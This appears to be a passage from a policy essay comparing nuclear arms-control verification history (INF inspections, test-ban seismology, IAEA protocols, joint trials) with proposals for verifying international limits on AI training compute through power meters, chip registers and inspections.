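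The INF talks support the theory best. In the first round, Washington proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The second round succeeded with access to one factory and a sensor that revealed little about permitted missiles. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is harder for the theory to explain. Distant seismometers exposed almost nothing and, with the right correction for the rock, measured Soviet tests well enough. The theory would predict quick ratification, but Washington spent years demanding a cable that exposed more. Coe and Vaynman could reply that American officials did not trust the seismometers, but that would not explain why, when their own scientists had known about the correction since 1965.

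### The same trade-off in an AI cluster

This trade-off can be quantified for power metering. On an A100, the largest hidden workload a verifier must allow for falls from 1.16 to 0.34 of capacity only if the prover reveals its clock speed and memory use and lets the verifier re-execute its work. The model weights a prover most wants to protect are on the same chips. A leak of those weights could do more damage than a leak from a missile base, because it would give a rival the capability itself, while a leak from a missile base would only help a rival plan an attack.

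A full chip register would reveal the locations of a country's data centres, and the MIRI draft would let other countries bomb them as a last resort. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so listing those adds less risk, but satellites would probably miss the small ones.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when the banned activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work. A software change can switch a cluster from serving customers to training, so a secret effort could succeed quickly. They expect less difficulty where civilian firms own the sites and the press reports freely, conditions more typical of American data centres than Chinese ones.

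AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", under which inspectors from rival countries could question a company's staff, examine its hardware, and have AI agents search its data. This would catch far more cheating than a meter. But it closely resembles the INF proposal that Washington could not accept when applied to itself, and a government should consider whether it would accept its rival's inspectors in its own laboratories before it suggests the idea.

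Coe and Vaynman mention three things that ease the trade-off: better sensing from outside, more open societies, and a third party that reports only whether a state has complied. The last works only if spies are kept out of the third party, but the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

### Who inspects, in the treaties that governments signed

Bilateral treaties rarely use a third party. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis from Uppsala University, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015:

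- **Bilateral treaties.** The parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, and an international organisation supplies the inspectors in 4.9%.
- **Multilateral treaties.** An international organisation supplies the inspectors in 47.4% of cases.
- **Remote monitoring.** International organisations use it eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA's permanent cameras and seals are an example.
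- **National technical means.** All 10 clauses against interfering with them, and all 7 bans on concealment, are in bilateral treaties.

These figures cover only treaties that governments signed and exclude failed talks, so an arrangement that wrecked ten negotiations and survived in one would look like a success. The comprehensive test ban of the early 1960s, for example, is excluded because the talks failed over inspections. A treaty with many mechanisms also counts several times. The figures are a good guide to what negotiators are used to, and they suggest that the United States and China would probably send their own inspectors, but they can't show which arrangement works best.

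Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. They would let unusual readings trigger inspections automatically, because governments hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector. This would remove the veto that weakens the MIRI draft, but the parties would have to set the alarm level carefully. At the strictest setting in the earlier power-meter example, 50 honest clusters would trigger 47 inspections a year.

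### Technical objections as political cover

A government that does not want an agreement can always ask for more accurate instruments. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more pessimistic and mocks the idea that hostile governments would limit weapons they consider critical to their goals.

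This explanation fits the Threshold Test Ban Treaty much better than the theory about exposure does. According to van der Vink and Paine, American supporters and opponents of a complete test ban both had reasons to delay ratification. Those reasons depended little on how accurate seismometers were. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to block one. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits and insisted that the Senate ratify this treaty, with better verification, before anyone considered them.

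The scanner dispute at Votkinsk counts against the explanation that talks stall for political reasons. Soviet officials accepted the scanner once a few experts had dealt with their technical complaints. If they had been using those complaints to escape the treaty, as they easily could have been, a change in how the machine stored its images would not have ended their refusal.

Political refusal can also explain almost any failure in hindsight, which makes it hard to test as an explanation. It helps to check whether a party changes its demands when the evidence changes. In the test ban talks, the United States asked for fewer inspections as the earthquake estimates fell, while the Soviet offers followed no published calculation. This suggests the data influenced the American position more than the Soviet one.

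Changes of leadership can help or hurt talks. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that the uncertainty such changes create can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise is consistent with that, but the leaders who took over during the Trilateral Initiative abandoned it.

The two governments have not yet got as far as a technical dispute over AI. Neither has publicly proposed an instrument that the other could reject, so lack of political interest explains the present situation better than any flaw in a meter or tap.

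### What a joint trial can settle

The main evidence for joint trials is the 1988 experiment, when an apparent American violation caused no crisis. In 1959, the delegations had shared measurements but settled little, because they had not agreed beforehand how to analyse them.

The Trilateral Initiative offers the least support for trials, because a demonstration on unclassified samples could not show that the machine would give the correct result for a real weapon component.

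AI has an advantage over warheads here, because two rivals could measure many of the error rates they need on a public model. A tap hashes a public model's traffic the same way as a secret model's, and a chip's rounding doesn't depend on who owns the weights. The rivals would still have to repeat some tests on the prover's own software. They would also have to hire people to try to cheat, which wasn't tested in 1988 because both teams wanted the right answer.

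A trial also needs a target. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three and requires at least one of them before its author would be confident that monitoring of inference clusters could substantially slow training:

- The prover accounts for more than 95% of the cluster's computation or memory.
- The verifier wipes the memory every few minutes.
- Re-running outputs cuts the capacity for hidden communication below 0.01%.

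The author knows of no prototype that reaches any of these. Frequent wipes look especially difficult. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory in a few hundred chips just once would take tens of minutes.

IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) adds that the American lead in AI tests and safeguards is far from guaranteed, so both countries would gain from sharing them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that cooperation between rivals also carries risks. For example, a trial showing which disguises fool a power meter would help the verifier improve the meter, but it would also help a future cheat choose a disguise. The parties might share error rates for honest work and keep some results of the attempts to fool the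 meter to themselves, as the IAEA does with some of its tests.

### Experts who keep meeting

The Group of Scientific Experts had settled on its basic design by 1978, and the 1996 test ban treaty's network still follows it. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013) attributes this partly to continuity. The group met for four weeks a year, had only two chairmen in 20 years, and kept hundreds of people busy between meetings. Its official link to the Geneva disarmament conference made it easier for governments to pay for stations and tests, but taking part did not commit them to negotiate a ban.

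Dahlman was one of the group's two chairmen, so he had reason to think well of it, but its design lasted 18 years, which is solid evidence in the group's favor.

Governments can manage without such a body, as they did with the INF detectors. They signed the treaty first, and their specialists then took two years to write the detailed procedure. That was possible because a neutron counter is simple and both leaders wanted the treaty. AI instruments are much more complicated, so governments that wait for a treaty before starting work could end up with limits that nobody can check.

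A permanent group of AI experts would also have a harder job than the seismologists, because they would have to repeat many of their tests for each generation of chips. Earthquakes produced the same kinds of waves in 1996 as in 1978, so the seismologists' old measurements remained useful.

### Advice from people who have negotiated

Experts can prepare an instrument, but diplomats still have to agree on how to use it. Mayhew and colleagues describe a three-day workshop in which 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers practised this by negotiating how to verify warheads in a tabletop exercise. They came from every UN regional group, and some came from countries with nuclear weapons.

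The group spent much of its time on an electronic "passport" for each warhead. It would store hashed data so that inspectors could confirm a warhead's identity without learning its design, much as a network tap stores hashes instead of customers' messages. In one session, the group combined initial declarations, on-site inspections and electronic tracking, with extra inspections whenever the records didn't match.

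The participants argued over whether the declaration should list all warheads or only those under treaty limits. Negotiators of a chip register would likewise have to decide whether to include small clusters. Most participants preferred to start with a narrow agreement and add detail later. Those from countries without nuclear weapons objected that if inspections were limited to the nuclear powers checking each other, everyone else would have to take their compliance on trust. Countries outside a US-China deal on AI could make the same complaint. The exercise shows where arguments are likely to start, but it can't show how hard governments would fight, because no participant had a real secret to lose.

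Former negotiators recommend that each side explain early which information it will never share, and that the parties separate the information they need to judge compliance from information that would merely be useful. They also stress precise language. In 2009, the US Secretary of State gave the Russian foreign minister a button that was meant to say "reset", but the Russian word on it meant "overload".

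Negotiators are sometimes vague on purpose, so that each side can read a clause in its own way. Mayhew and colleagues accept this for side issues but warn that it can cause trouble later. In a compute agreement, vagueness would be dangerous in any clause about measurement. A company's reported compute can more than double depending on how "utilisation" in the EU guidelines is read.

### Chips that do lawful and forbidden work

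Nuclear inspectors looked for missiles, warheads and plutonium, most of which have few everyday uses, but a chip that trains a banned model can also run a customer service chatbot. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to restrain military competition over a technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses.

AI chips are more like the aircraft of the 1920s than the battleships. Factories could quickly switch from making commercial planes to making bombers, and the great powers never agreed on a limit for aircraft. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have banned all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made cheating easy to see but required a very large sacrifice. Inference-only chips are a milder version of this idea, giving up some lawful uses to make forbidden training harder to do and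 easier to notice.

Private ownership of the sites adds another party to the talks. A government can promise access to a missile base because it owns it, but it needs legal power over a company's data centre to promise access there. China already requires companies to register and test their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, while the White House Accord is voluntary. Companies can also hire inspectors away. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and senior frontier AI engineers' salaries at $500,000 to $3 million.

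### Changing the technical rules without a new treaty

The inspection procedures that came with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 still largely work, because chemical weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, according to the same Uppsala analysis, so a treaty that fixed every conversion ratio and alarm level in its main text would soon be out of date. To avoid this, negotiators usually put the lasting obligations in the treaty and the technical details in an annex or protocol that is easier to change.

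The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 showed that the IAEA needed more power to look beyond declared sites. Its Board of Governors approved a Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, give inspectors access to more places, and issue them visas for repeated visits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not change, so nobody had to reopen the bargain between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

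The revision still took six years, long enough for several generations of AI chips, and each country must accept the protocol separately. Negotiating new legal powers may justify that much time, but updating the figure for a new chip's energy per operation does not. An AI agreement could let a technical body update measured values on a fixed schedule, while governments decided any changes to inspectors' rights. A new chip might be counted at its theoretical peak speed until both sides had tested it, which would give its owner a reason to cooperate with the tests.

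Even a measured value can change the substance of a deal. If the seismic magnitude limit proposed in 1960 had taken effect, later measurements would have shown that it was far stricter for the Soviet Union, and negotiators would have had to decide whether to hold the magnitude or the kilotons constant. The drafters of a compute limit face a similar choice, because better algorithms steadily reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability. They should say in the main text whether the annex is meant to hold FLOP or capability constant, so that nobody can settle this later as a technical correction.
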